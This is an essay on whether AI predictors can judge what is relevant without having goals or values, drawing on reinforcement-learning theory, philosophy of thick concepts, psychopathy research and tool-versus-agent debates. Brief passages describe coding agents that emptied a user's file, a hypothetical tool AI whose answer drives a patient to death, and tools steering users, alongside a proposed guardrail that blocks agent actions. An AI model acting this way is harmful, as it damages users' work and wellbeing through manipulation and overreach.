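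Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, use a small grid to show how the information an agent needs depends on what it has to preserve. The state consists of the agent's coordinates, X and Y, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, raise the counter for a fixed penalty, or change the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour. It has to track X, Y and the colour to preserve the value of every action. It needs only X and Y to preserve the best action and its value, because changing the colour is never worth doing. It needs only X to preserve the best action alone.

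If the colour and the counter can each take 100 values, there are 10,000 states for each position. Dropping the counter reduces this to 100, and dropping both reduces it to one.

Forgetting everything except the best action can mislead an agent that still has to plan. Suppose an agent should turn left at two junctions, but one is five minutes from the clinic and the other is five hours away. If it treats them as the same place, it knows what to do at either one but can't tell which to head for. Walsh and colleagues report that the first four kinds of abstraction always lead a standard planner to the best policy, while the fifth sometimes doesn't.

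A goal can also determine how facts should be combined. The second manager should send the truck by the coast road only if the bridge is open and there are no nests. If a predictor had room for only one yes-or-no answer, it could store "open and free of nests", which would give this manager an expected utility of 82, the same as knowing both facts separately. Storing whether there are nests would still reduce log loss more, by 1 bit rather than 0.97. The first manager would also get 82 from the combined answer, but would get 94 from knowing whether the bridge is open.

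The first kind of abstraction depends partly on reward, though it looks neutral because it preserves forecasts. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it so that two states belong in the same group only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to each group with the same probability from both.

The condition about rewards is essential because, without it, an agent could put every state into a single group and predict with perfect accuracy that any action would lead to that group. The review adds that researchers can build such abstractions without modelling rewards explicitly, but something else must then keep the groups from merging. This could be an observation that the agent has to predict, and someone or something has to choose that observation.

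### Models that are wrong where it doesn't matter

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to the model that an agent uses for planning. A planner keeps an estimate v of how much reward it can expect from each state, and improves this estimate with a *Bellman update*:

T[v](s) = E[r(s, A) + γ × v(S′)]

Here s is the current state, A is the action the policy chooses, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value estimates if they produce the same updates for all of them. A planner that uses only those policies and estimates will get the same results from either model.

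For the first manager, a model of the roads that left out birds would be value equivalent to the truth. The model would be inaccurate about the coast road but would still work perfectly well for delivering vaccines.

Grimm and colleagues prove that ordinary training can miss such a model. If none of the models an agent can represent is completely true, but one is value equivalent to the truth, minimising log loss may still select another, because it favours the best compromise over all possible uses. They compared the two kinds of training in a four-room maze, a ball-catching game, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. In the maze and the ball game, training for value equivalence led to better decisions in every comparison, especially when the models had little capacity.

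However, each new policy or value estimate that a model must work for rules out some of the false models. In a world with 100 states and 4 actions, 4 suitably different policies and 100 independent value estimates rule out every set of forecasts except the true one. A predictor that must work for enough different goals therefore can't be skewed towards any of them. This is the best case for a purely epistemic kind of relevance, but it requires a system with enough capacity to represent the truth and a world that someone has already divided into 100 states.

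### Exploring before anyone states a goal

An agent can also gather its data without a goal and receive one later. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function and must work out a nearly optimal policy from the data it already has. The method works for any number of reward functions, even if an opponent chooses them.

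The method gives the agent temporary goals of its own. For each state and time step, the agent learns policies with the sole aim of reaching that state at that time. It then collects data by picking among these policies at random and following them, and uses the data to estimate where each action leads.

An agent that explores without knowing the reward needs roughly S times as many attempts as one that knows the reward from the start, where S is the number of states. In a world of 1,000 states, it needs about 1,000 times as much exploration, ignoring smaller factors. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this dependence on S in the worst case.

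An agent that doesn't know its reward can need much less experience when the world has a known structure. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022) study problems in which a short list of features determines both the rewards and where actions lead. In these problems, the amount of experience needed grows with the number of features in the same way whether or not the agent knows the reward. But the agent is given the list of features at the start, so much of the selection of what is relevant has already happened.

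Jin and colleagues' agent also ignores states that it could hardly ever reach under any policy. They can show that this is safe because they assume that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, so a state reached once in a million attempts can barely change the total reward. If a rare accident could be a million times worse than a late delivery, the agent would have ignored something very important. The method therefore doesn't need a goal, but it has to assume a limit on how much any outcome can matter.

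So the argument from limited resources shows only that knowing the goal reduces how much a system needs to explore, sometimes enormously. A system can still collect useful facts without knowing what they will be for.

### Goals require forecasts, but do forecasts require goals?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a connection in the other direction, from goals to forecasts. The proof covers agents that accept many different goals, including long sequences of steps. If such an agent achieves its goals nearly as often as the best possible agent would, its choices alone are enough to work out how likely each action is to lead to each result. In that sense it must contain a *world model*, even if its designers never gave it one.

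The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how likely the agent thinks the bridge is to be closed. We let it choose between two goals for its next 100 trips by the coast road, either finding the bridge closed at most r times or finding it closed more than r times. The agent can't affect the bridge, so the best it can do is choose the likelier goal. If we repeat the offer with larger values of r, a competent agent will switch from the second goal to the first when r is about 20, and we can infer that it puts the probability of a closed bridge at about 0.2.

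For an action that leads to a given result with probability P, the error in this estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. With P = 0.2 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.057 if δ = 0 and at most 0.08 if δ = 0.5.

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that pursues only immediate results can behave perfectly even though no one can infer anything about these probabilities from its choices. Agents with limited foresight or skill can also lack knowledge of rare events.

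The original theorem assumes that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and requires the agent to succeed on far fewer goals.

Other results link the agent's world model more closely to its tasks. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) shows that good average performance on a family of prediction tasks selects for the predictive structure those tasks test. According to *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), competence with a limited set of actions implies an accurate model of those actions only. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent of the kind they study can't keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for all goals, however long. Agents often succeed, they point out,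 with a completely wrong model of matters irrelevant to their goals, so an agent that is excellent at delivering vaccines could be badly mistaken about birds.

These theorems assume an agent that achieves goals and show that its choices contain forecasts. An argument that relevance requires goal-directedness would need the converse, that anything which forecasts the right things must have goals, and none of the theorems shows this. In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, the agent also takes its goals from whoever is testing it and doesn't prefer any of them over the others. The proof establishes only that the agent has a world model, not that it uses the model to plan, so the theorem doesn't explain how the agent finds the relevant part of the model in time.

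### What people choose to write down

Language models are first trained on text, and people have already selected what goes into it. In this stage, called pre-training, a model predicts the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and every token normally counts equally toward the loss. Subjects that people write about at length therefore contribute more to the loss than subjects they rarely mention.

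Suppose the one-fact predictor has to predict a haulage firm's log, in which the dispatchers write about the bridge twice as often as about the nests. Storing the fact about the bridge now saves 2 × 0.72 = 1.44 bits for every bit that storing the one about the nests would save, so the predictor stores the fact about the bridge. Nobody has given it the firm's priorities, but the dispatchers' habit of writing more often about the bridge weights its errors roughly as the first manager would want.

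What people write down is often a poor record of how common things are. Suppose the bridge is closed on 20 out of 100 days, and dispatchers mention it on 90% of the days when it is closed and 5% of the days when it is open. They will write 18 entries about a closed bridge and 4 about an open one, so about 82% of the entries will report a closure. A model that used the share of entries to estimate how often the bridge is closed would be badly wrong, but it would have learned something true about what dispatchers consider worth recording.

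The values of the people who wrote the firm's log clearly shaped what went into it, and that selection can leave gaps. If nobody at the firm ever wrote about nests, a model that learned only from the log would have no reason to mention them. A model trained on a wider range of text would also have learned from conservation officers' reports, but it would still have to recognise that they are relevant to a vaccine delivery.

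Developers then commonly train the model on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This can change which facts the model mentions without changing the information it has stored.

Suppose that before this training, half of a model's answers about the delivery mention the nests. Raters prefer the shorter answer without the nests 70% of the time. In a common version of the method, the two answers' scores then differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training multiplies the odds of mentioning the nests by e^(−0.85/β), where β controls how close the model stays to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.2, only about 1.4% of the model's answers will mention the nests, although 30% of the ratings favoured mentioning them.

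The model may be as good as ever at forecasting how a truck affects nesting birds if asked. But it now rarely mentions them, so a user who hasn't thought of birds probably won't hear about them.

Training on ratings also brings a system closer to having a goal. It favours answers for their effect on the people who read them, whereas Bengio and colleagues' proposed Predictor would never learn from the effects of its answers. It is debatable whether a model that has learned to please raters is pursuing their approval. Either way, the predictor trained on the haulage firm's log learned to keep the right fact without any ratings.

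### Heylighen's argument that prediction and valuation are inseparable

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) concludes from the way language models learn that prediction and valuation are inseparable in practice. He argues that this is why language models can identify what is relevant.

Heylighen begins with living things. An animal spits out a bitter berry because natural selection has favoured animals that dislike the taste of poison. The unpleasant taste is both a valuation and an implicit prediction that the berry will make the animal ill. Vision likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the neutral background. He concludes that values work as "relevance filters", which determine what an organism considers at all.

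He then argues that any intelligence in the real world needs such filters. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows some 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences. A 500-word answer from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. No computer could evaluate them all, so a system without filters would run into the frame problem.

According to Heylighen, language models avoid this because they generate only plausible continuations, and what is plausible depends on the values of the people who wrote the text the models were trained on. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly write something like "wrong", and one asked to design a paperclip factory won't propose human flesh as a raw material. He therefore rejects Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, in the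 case of language models.

Heylighen does not think the models care about anything. In his view, they have "acquired preferences" rather than inherent values, take their goals from users, and feel nothing. He draws on Vervaeke's work on relevance realization but disagrees with Vervaeke and Jaeger's view that only living things can judge what is relevant.

His account of animals is plausible, but it doesn't show that prediction and valuation are inseparable. A poisoner can use the prediction that a berry will make someone ill without sharing the animal's reason for avoiding it. The two evolved together in animals because animals needed both at once.

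Like the frame problem, the number of possible word sequences shows that a system needs some filter, but not that the filter must consist of values. A language model avoids evaluating all 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers by choosing one word at a time. It scores 10,000 candidates for each word, or 5 million in total. A similar model trained on temperature readings would narrow its options in the same way without learning anyone's ethics. In text, grammar and subject matter alone exclude nearly all of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences.

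Heylighen's claim that models absorb values from text is stronger. But what people tend to mention, praise or condemn is also a fact about the world, and a system can predict it like any other. A model trained on enough dispatchers' logs can predict that a dispatcher will ask about the bridge, and one also trained on conservation reports can predict that an officer will ask about nests. A model that writes both lists can't be applying a single set of values, since the lists reflect different priorities.

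If a prompt makes a criminal plan the most likely continuation, a model that predicts accurately will produce one. Crime novels, histories and court records contain many plans for murder and theft, although Heylighen thinks it highly unlikely that a model's training texts would include them. But he also says that developers must train models to refuse requests for help with bombs or blackmail, which would be unnecessary if knowledge of how to do such things always came with a reluctance to use it.

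Heylighen could reply that these are exceptions, and that in ordinary use human values screen every step a model takes. They probably do screen out the use of human flesh in the paperclip factory, but they screen out subtler harms less reliably. The coding agents that emptied a user's file to avoid duplicating its contents had learned from a vast amount of human text, yet they still treated a harmful step as plausible.

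The orthogonality thesis is also a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Heylighen gives good reason to expect that a model trained on human writing will start out with something like ordinary human priorities, but he doesn't rule out someone directing its knowledge towards other ends. A saboteur could ask the model which facts a careful dispatcher would check, then use the answer to spoil the vaccines.

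### Can a predictor report probabilities and leave the values to others?

Philosophers of science have a different argument for finding values in prediction, the argument from *inductive risk*. In a 1953 paper, Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide how much evidence is enough, and the answer depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science.

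The same applies to a predictor that has to announce whether the bridge will be open. Suppose the coast road is worth 100 if the bridge is open and 0 if it is closed, as it was to the first manager. Someone who values the inland road at 95 should then avoid the coast road as soon as the chance of closure exceeds 0.05. The threshold is 0.3 for someone who values the inland road at 70 and 0.7 for someone who values it at 30, so no single rule for announcing that the bridge will be open suits all three.

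Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. If the predicted chance of closure is 0.2, the manager who values the inland road at 95 will send the truck inland, and the other two will choose the coast road. All three managers can use the same report, and the predictor needs no information about what they want.

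Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.2 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.2 is the right figure, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough to accept it. This argument is less convincing for a machine, which can output 0.2 without first deciding whether to accept that figure. But the machine's developers must decide when it is accurate enough to use, and that decision depends on how harmful its errors would be.

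Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices scientists make before they reach a conclusion. Her examples include studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same liver slides three times between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Anyone who classifies a borderline slide risks either a false alarm or a missed danger, and the classification then becomes part of the data.

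In Jeffrey's defence, the pathologists could have given a probability for every slide. That would be tedious for people, but a computer can easily carry thousands of uncertain classifications through a calculation. A machine can therefore follow Jeffrey's advice much further than a human scientist could, though someone would still need to decide that it should look for tumours.

Following Jeffrey's advice would not have helped the first manager. The one-fact predictor already follows it, since it never accepts or rejects anything and reports a correct probability of 0.2 every morning. The forecast is unhelpful because the predictor uses its only memory for the nests, so the probability never changes. Jeffrey's reply keeps values out of the forecast, but it doesn't determine which forecasts a limited system should improve.

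That choice has to depend on some goal, so the goal-relative reading still holds. The value-shaped reading holds for systems that learn from human text and ratings, but it need not hold for every predictor. A system trained on road sensors might rank facts by how uncertain they are, and that order would not reflect anyone's priorities. Neither of the stronger readings follows from how predictors learn. In the first manager's case, an engineer could double the weight on errors about the bridge, and the predictor would then store the right fact while still only predicting.

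## Can a system report what matters to people without caring about it?

The engineer who puts extra weight on errors about the bridge has to know what the first manager wants, but doesn't have to want it too. What a person values is a fact about that person, and a system could learn such facts and use them to choose what to report. Similarly, a detective who has no interest in rare stamps can learn that a thief is after them and work out which shop the thief will watch.

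### Knowing a value and holding it

The claim that the conservation officer cares about nests is true or false regardless of who believes it, and you can check it by asking her or reading her letters to the council. The claim that disturbing nests is bad is an evaluation, and a person can reject it while knowing that the officer accepts it. A system that selects facts for her needs information about what she cares about, and it seems to need no other information about values.

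A system can also be uncertain about what someone values, and it can handle this the same way as uncertainty about the bridge. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.7 to working for the first manager, to whom a check for nests was worth nothing, and 0.3 to working for the second, to whom the check was worth 5 points. On average the check is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points. If it takes somebody's time worth 1 point, the system should make the check unless the probability of working for the second manager falls below 0.2.

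This works well when people have spelled out their values, but they rarely do. The clinic is more likely to just ask for a warning about any journey that would be cruel to an animal. The system then has to recognise cruelty in situations the clinic never described, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can do this without caring about cruelty themselves.

### Could an outsider learn to recognise cruelty?

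Philosophers call "cruel" a *thick concept* because it both describes and evaluates an act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the term to a 1985 book by Bernard Williams. "Wrong" is a thin concept, since calling an act wrong tells you very little about what happened.

Non-cognitivists hold, roughly, that moral judgments express attitudes and don't state facts. In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom says they claim that a thick concept, such as cruelty, can be separated into a description and an evaluation, and that a person can master the description alone. If so, a system could learn which acts are cruel without disapproving of them.

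John McDowell argued in 1981 that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a concept like cruelty may not be separable. He thought that however many cruel acts we describe in neutral terms, there might be nothing in those terms that groups just these acts together. Someone who had only the neutral descriptions would then be unable to tell which new acts were cruel.

Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes several examples that philosophers have used to support this idea. Margaret Little notes that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, whereas a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel. Simon Kirchin imagines a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing may still be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings.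 Debbie Roberts concludes that an outsider could not learn to copy how insiders use such a concept without engaging with the evaluations they use it to make.

This would be a serious problem for the clinic's agent. It might learn from examples that crushing a nest is cruel but see nothing wrong with parking across the only gap through which a ewe can reach her lamb.

But McDowell's argument does not require caring. As Väyrynen describes it, the outsiders who fail are those who neither have the concept nor try to engage with the concerns behind it. An anthropologist can spend years learning what a community counts as sacrilege, get good at predicting what will offend, and still be an atheist. McDowell would need a further argument to show that the anthropologist must share the community's faith.

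Väyrynen also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with values. It is just as hard to say what all painful things have in common without using the word "painful", and philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" or "red". Some of biologists' concepts for the structure of organisms can't be put in terms of genes and molecules either, because a structure may develop normally after a gene is knocked out. If Väyrynen is right, a system that learns "cruel" faces much the same problem as one that learns "horse", and image-recognition programs learn to recognise horses from examples, without a definition.

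Väyrynen adds that he could find no direct argument in the literature that evaluative concepts lack a neutral pattern. McDowell said only that they need not have one.

### Does a learnable concept need a pattern?

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) argued that there must be a pattern. Suppose we learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, then return to our original view when we learn that many more lives were lost as a result. Each change of verdict follows a piece of neutral information.

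Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the main argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith. People are finite, so they learn a word such as "game" or "cruel" from a limited number of examples, and they can then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that the examples share something the learner has picked up. It may be extremely complicated, and it may be a list of alternatives, so that every game has feature F₁ or F₂ or F₃ although no single feature belongs to them all.

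They also appeal to the principle that words apply to things because of how those things are. We ask people who defend abortion why they oppose infanticide, because we expect acts that are judged differently to differ in some other way too. If right acts had nothing in common except being right, it would be a mystery how people use the word "right" consistently.

Tsu thinks this proves less than it seems to. If the pattern is simple enough to learn, it is odd that nobody has managed to state it, and if it is too complicated to state, we need to explain how anyone learns it. Psychologists have found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than a penguin, which suggests they have learned what typical birds are like rather than a feature all birds share. People also quite consistently call both jadeite and nephrite "jade", although the two minerals differ in structure and chemistry.

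These are good objections to the claim that all cruel acts must share a property, but they are much weaker evidence that an outsider couldn't learn to recognise cruel acts. A machine can learn what is typical of birds, and it can learn from labelled samples to call two different minerals by the same name. As long as the machine gets new cases right, it hardly matters for the clinic's purposes whether what it has learned counts as a real pattern.

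Tsu's most relevant objection comes from McDowell's side of the debate. In China, an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents may be performing an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not realise that they express filial piety. On this view, people who use the concept competently share a way of life, and that way of life groups the acts together.

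The example shows that watching dances is not enough, but not that the foreigner has to become a devoted son. He could ask the neighbours why they approve, read the stories that parents tell their children, and make mistakes until someone corrects him. At first he lacks a great deal of information about what people there care about and why, but he can acquire it without feeling anything in particular about his own parents.

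### What trained models add

A neural network can learn a pattern too complicated to state. Training makes very many small corrections to the network's internal numbers, so nobody has to write the pattern down. This doesn't prove that people learn the same way, but it removes one reason to think they can't.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews attempts to train models on moral judgments. The researchers who built a benchmark called ETHICS in 2020 found that early models showed some promise in predicting how people generally respond to moral dilemmas. A later system, Delphi, gave answers that many people found intuitive. It also coped better with small changes of context, and Kirchin's chocolate example depends on such changes.

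These models differ from the outsiders Roberts had in mind, though, because they learned from text in which people call things cruel, deny it, apologise and argue, or from judgments people made for training, rather than from neutral descriptions of acts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) holds that evaluative judgments can't be reduced to observable features, but also that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts by imitating how people write. Both could be true, in which case a model's success would be compatible with McDowell's claim about neutral patterns, but would still show that something can acquire an evaluative concept from other people's use of it, with no obvious need for concerns of its own.

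It is harder to tell whether models have acquired the concept or a simpler substitute. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) uses BERT, a language model from 2018, to illustrate how hard it is to generalise from one moral situation to another, and contrasts this with telling whether a text is positive or negative. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines 14 models for parts that affect moral answers, and points out that such a part could be responding to the moral content, to any judgment about how to behave, including etiquette, or to a cue word. A part that responds to the word "cruel" would not help with the ewe and her lamb, because nobody there has used the word.

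A system that reports what people value should also report how much they disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models mostly agree with the majority of people about whom a driverless car should save, but show almost absolute preferences where human opinion is more evenly spread. Like training on ratings, this tendency could leave the nests out of nearly every answer even if a large minority wanted to hear about them.

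Delphi's critics also argued that the people whose judgments it had learned from came from a narrow range of backgrounds, and that its makers presented it as a possible future source of moral judgment when it was at best a record of those people's judgments. A system can report that most of the people asked would call an act cruel. If it outputs "This is cruel" on the same evidence, it is making a judgment, and it no longer separates knowledge of values from values themselves.

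### People who seem to know without caring

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, little empathy or guilt, and antisocial behaviour. If people with psychopathy can tell what is morally wrong as well as anyone else, a person can know what matters to others while caring very little about it.

*Psychopaths and blame* describes a test, first designed for children, that much of the research uses. The experimenter asks whether an act would be all right if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three will accept talking in class if the teacher permits it, but they say hitting is wrong even with permission. In the 1990s the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to a small group of psychopaths, who tended to say none of the acts was acceptable, whoever allowed it. The usual explanation is that psychopaths lack empathy, so they don't see a victim's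 suffering as a reason against an act, separate from the rules.

But a prisoner may condemn everything for other reasons, such as wanting to appear reformed. The test also does not separate what a person accepts from what the person knows about society's standards, which is the distinction at issue here.

In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl changed the test to deal with this. They had 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy sort acts into those that are morally wrong and those that only break a convention, and compared them with healthy people outside prison. Because the prisoners had to choose between two categories that the researchers had defined beforehand, calling everything immoral would have lowered their test scores. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some of its components did, as did other things such as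 IQ. The components matter because the total combines emotional traits with others like impulsiveness and with criminal history, so it could conceal a link with one of them.

Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser reached a similar result in 2010. The psychopaths they studied judged moral dilemmas in the same pattern as healthy people and non-psychopathic delinquents. All three groups thought it worse to harm someone by physical contact than from a distance.

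*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a statistically significant but small relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgment. The relation is not zero, but one this small is difficult to square with the idea that people need normal moral feelings to judge at all.

*Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a study that tried to separate knowing society's moral standards from accepting them. The researchers gave American online workers moral dilemmas and asked some whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. If psychopathic traits affect only what people know about society's standards, the traits should be equally related to both kinds of answer. The results suggested that the traits are related both to people's knowledge of those standards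 and to their personal standards.

The strongest evidence on the other side concerns fear. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the usual moral dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without picturing anyone's distress. When the study asked separately about causing distress and causing physical harm, people with more psychopathic traits judged differently from others, especially about causing fear. They may fail to notice that a threat will frighten someone, or they may know it will and not count that against the threat.

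So the evidence suggests that people can know much of what matters to others without caring about it, though those who don't care seem to know slightly less. As with Damasio's patients, this evidence is limited because the experimenters describe each act and ask about it. A man who correctly sorts "hitting" from "talking in class" on a form might still walk past a frightened child without realising that anything was wrong. People with psychopathy also grew up among others who cared and who told them, often at length, what was wrong with their behaviour, and language models have learned from the same kind of source.

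### Is a language model's judgment only a prediction?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models judge at all. They divide human judgment into seven stages, from taking in a scene to a final judgment that reflects a person's values, and match each stage with something a language model does. At the last stage, they say, the model makes a probabilistic prediction where a person would make a value-sensitive judgment. A person who judges badly may lose friends or a job, whereas a model's mistakes have no consequences for the model. In their view, training on human ratings makes a model behave as if it had preferences without giving it any.

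Quattrociocchi and colleagues may well be right that models don't care. They argue for this without testing it experimentally, but few people would say that today's models have shown they have a stake in anything. It doesn't follow that models can't pick out what matters. In humans, they say, emotions "signal relevance", while a model has only statistics at that stage. But the routing program's learned priorities were also only statistics, and they could still rank the bridge above the birthday.

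They also claim that models follow patterns in text and form no model of the world. A language model does output a probability for each possible next word, but that doesn't settle how it computes those probabilities. A chess program outputs only a move, yet it evaluates thousands of positions to find one. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, report that a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the model's behaviour changed. Freire and colleagues warn that this falls short of understanding in the human sense. The result still shows that a system can predict text by keeping track of what the text is about.

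Freire and colleagues separate two abilities that Quattrociocchi and colleagues tend to treat together. *Moral competence* is the ability to identify and weigh morally relevant considerations, while *moral agency* is the ability to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what one does. Freire and colleagues say that if competence also requires concern for others, current models lack it, but one can still ask how well a model finds and uses morally relevant information.

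This is hard to measure. Freire and colleagues describe what Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*, which is that a model's good answer to a moral question may come from reasoning about the case or from a similar case in its training data. Haas and colleagues also worry that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives without holding any of them. That would be a fault in a moral adviser, but it is close to necessary in a system that is supposed to tell two managers different things, as long as the system keeps track of whose perspective it is using.

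### Tools that only inform

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the group had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes better than he can and displays one for him to use or ignore.

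*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions of the two kinds of system. Both first calculate which action would raise some quantity P the most. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool summarises the calculation "in a user-friendly manner", including the action, its likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that would also do well. Suppose someone asks how to prevent human suffering, and the system finds two ways: killing everyone or curing all diseases. An agent might kill everyone, whereas a tool would show both plans to a person, who would choose the cure.

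Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that the summary hides most of the difficulty. An action has endless consequences, so a tool has to choose which ones to show. He restated the task as bringing the user's beliefs about the "relevant consequences" closer to reality, and said that a program needs a model of the user as well as the world to do this. His example was Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. If you ask it why you should move a pawn, the complete answer is a tree of billions of possible games, and something has to pick out the two or three lines of play that would mean anything to you.

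The clinic's agent has the same problem when it recommends the inland road. Its summary should mention arriving 40 minutes later but leave out using third gear more often. If the agent has no information that people mind a terrible side effect of the plan, it could leave that out too, and a person who reads the summary would then approve the plan.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a tool needs no information about values. But Yudkowsky asks for a tool that knows what the user wants, and he doesn't claim that the tool has to want it too. So far, his view is consistent with the separating reply.

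His more damaging point is that a tool that chooses its words by predicting how they will change the user's beliefs is trying to bring about a result in the world, namely in the user's head. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers, with great confidence, that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and dies soon after as a result, which makes the answer accurate and ends the disease at no cost. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists similar dangers, such as that a system might steer its users towards easy and useless questions, or might make the world simpler to predict it better.

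A designer can avoid this by having the tool choose what to report without considering how the user will react. The tool could estimate what the user values, calculate which consequences bear most on the user's choice, and print those. Its summaries would be clumsier because it couldn't adjust them to what the user will understand. That seems acceptable for a route planner, but a person may not be able to follow such a summary of a plan with thousands of steps.

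### Who asks the Scientist AI its questions?

Bengio and colleagues' proposal of 2025, called *Scientist AI*, is a tool of this second kind. It has one part that produces theories to explain the available data and another that answers questions by using those theories. It doesn't settle on a single theory, but weights each one by how probable the data make it:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

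Suppose two theories about birds are equally probable. Under the first, the probability that a passing truck drives birds off their nests for good is 0.6, and under the second it is 0.1. The system's answer is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If there is an even chance that any birds are nesting by the coast road, the probability that the truck will drive some off is 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a guardrail. Before another AI agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a set limit. The truck could take the coast road under a limit of 0.2 but not under a limit of 0.1, and someone other than the guardrail has to set the limit. The 2026 Predictor's training leaves out the effects of its answers, which is meant to deal with cases like Yudkowsky's patient.

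A question may come from a scientist asking about a hypothesis, or from the supervised agent, which supplies one each time it proposes an action. But the guardrail's question, "Will this cause harm?", contains an evaluative concept, "harm", so McDowell's problem arises again. If the developers replace "harm" with a list, such as injury, theft and spoiled medicine, the guardrail will answer accurately about everything on the list but will never check the nests.

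They could instead have it predict a person's reaction, such as how likely the clinic's manager or the conservation officer would be to object to the journey after learning its effects. Whether someone objects is an ordinary fact, and records of past complaints provide some evidence. To predict this well, the system has to consider whatever would lead these people to object, including nests, even if nobody has listed them. The Explainer in Bengio and colleagues' design would then have a reason to mention nests, because they help predict the answer.

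This seems to me the best case for judging relevance with no goals beyond accuracy, — and it still leaves two choices to people.

Someone has to decide whose objections count, since the officer and the manager will object to different things. Someone also has to decide how much the imagined person knows. People complain only about damage they find out about, so a system trained on complaints would learn to expect none about nests that nobody visits. Asking what people would say if they knew everything avoids this problem, but the system would have to extrapolate, because no records exist of such people.

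### Will a system that does not care look hard enough?

A dispatcher who cares about the delivery may keep thinking about it after finishing the checklist, while a program with nothing at stake has no such reason to continue. The checklist is enough in familiar cases, so the difference should appear in unfamiliar ones, where the danger is something nobody has listed. This fits with Quattrociocchi and colleagues' remark that a model's errors have no consequences for it, and with Jaeger and colleagues' view that only a living thing can turn a vague situation into a definite problem.

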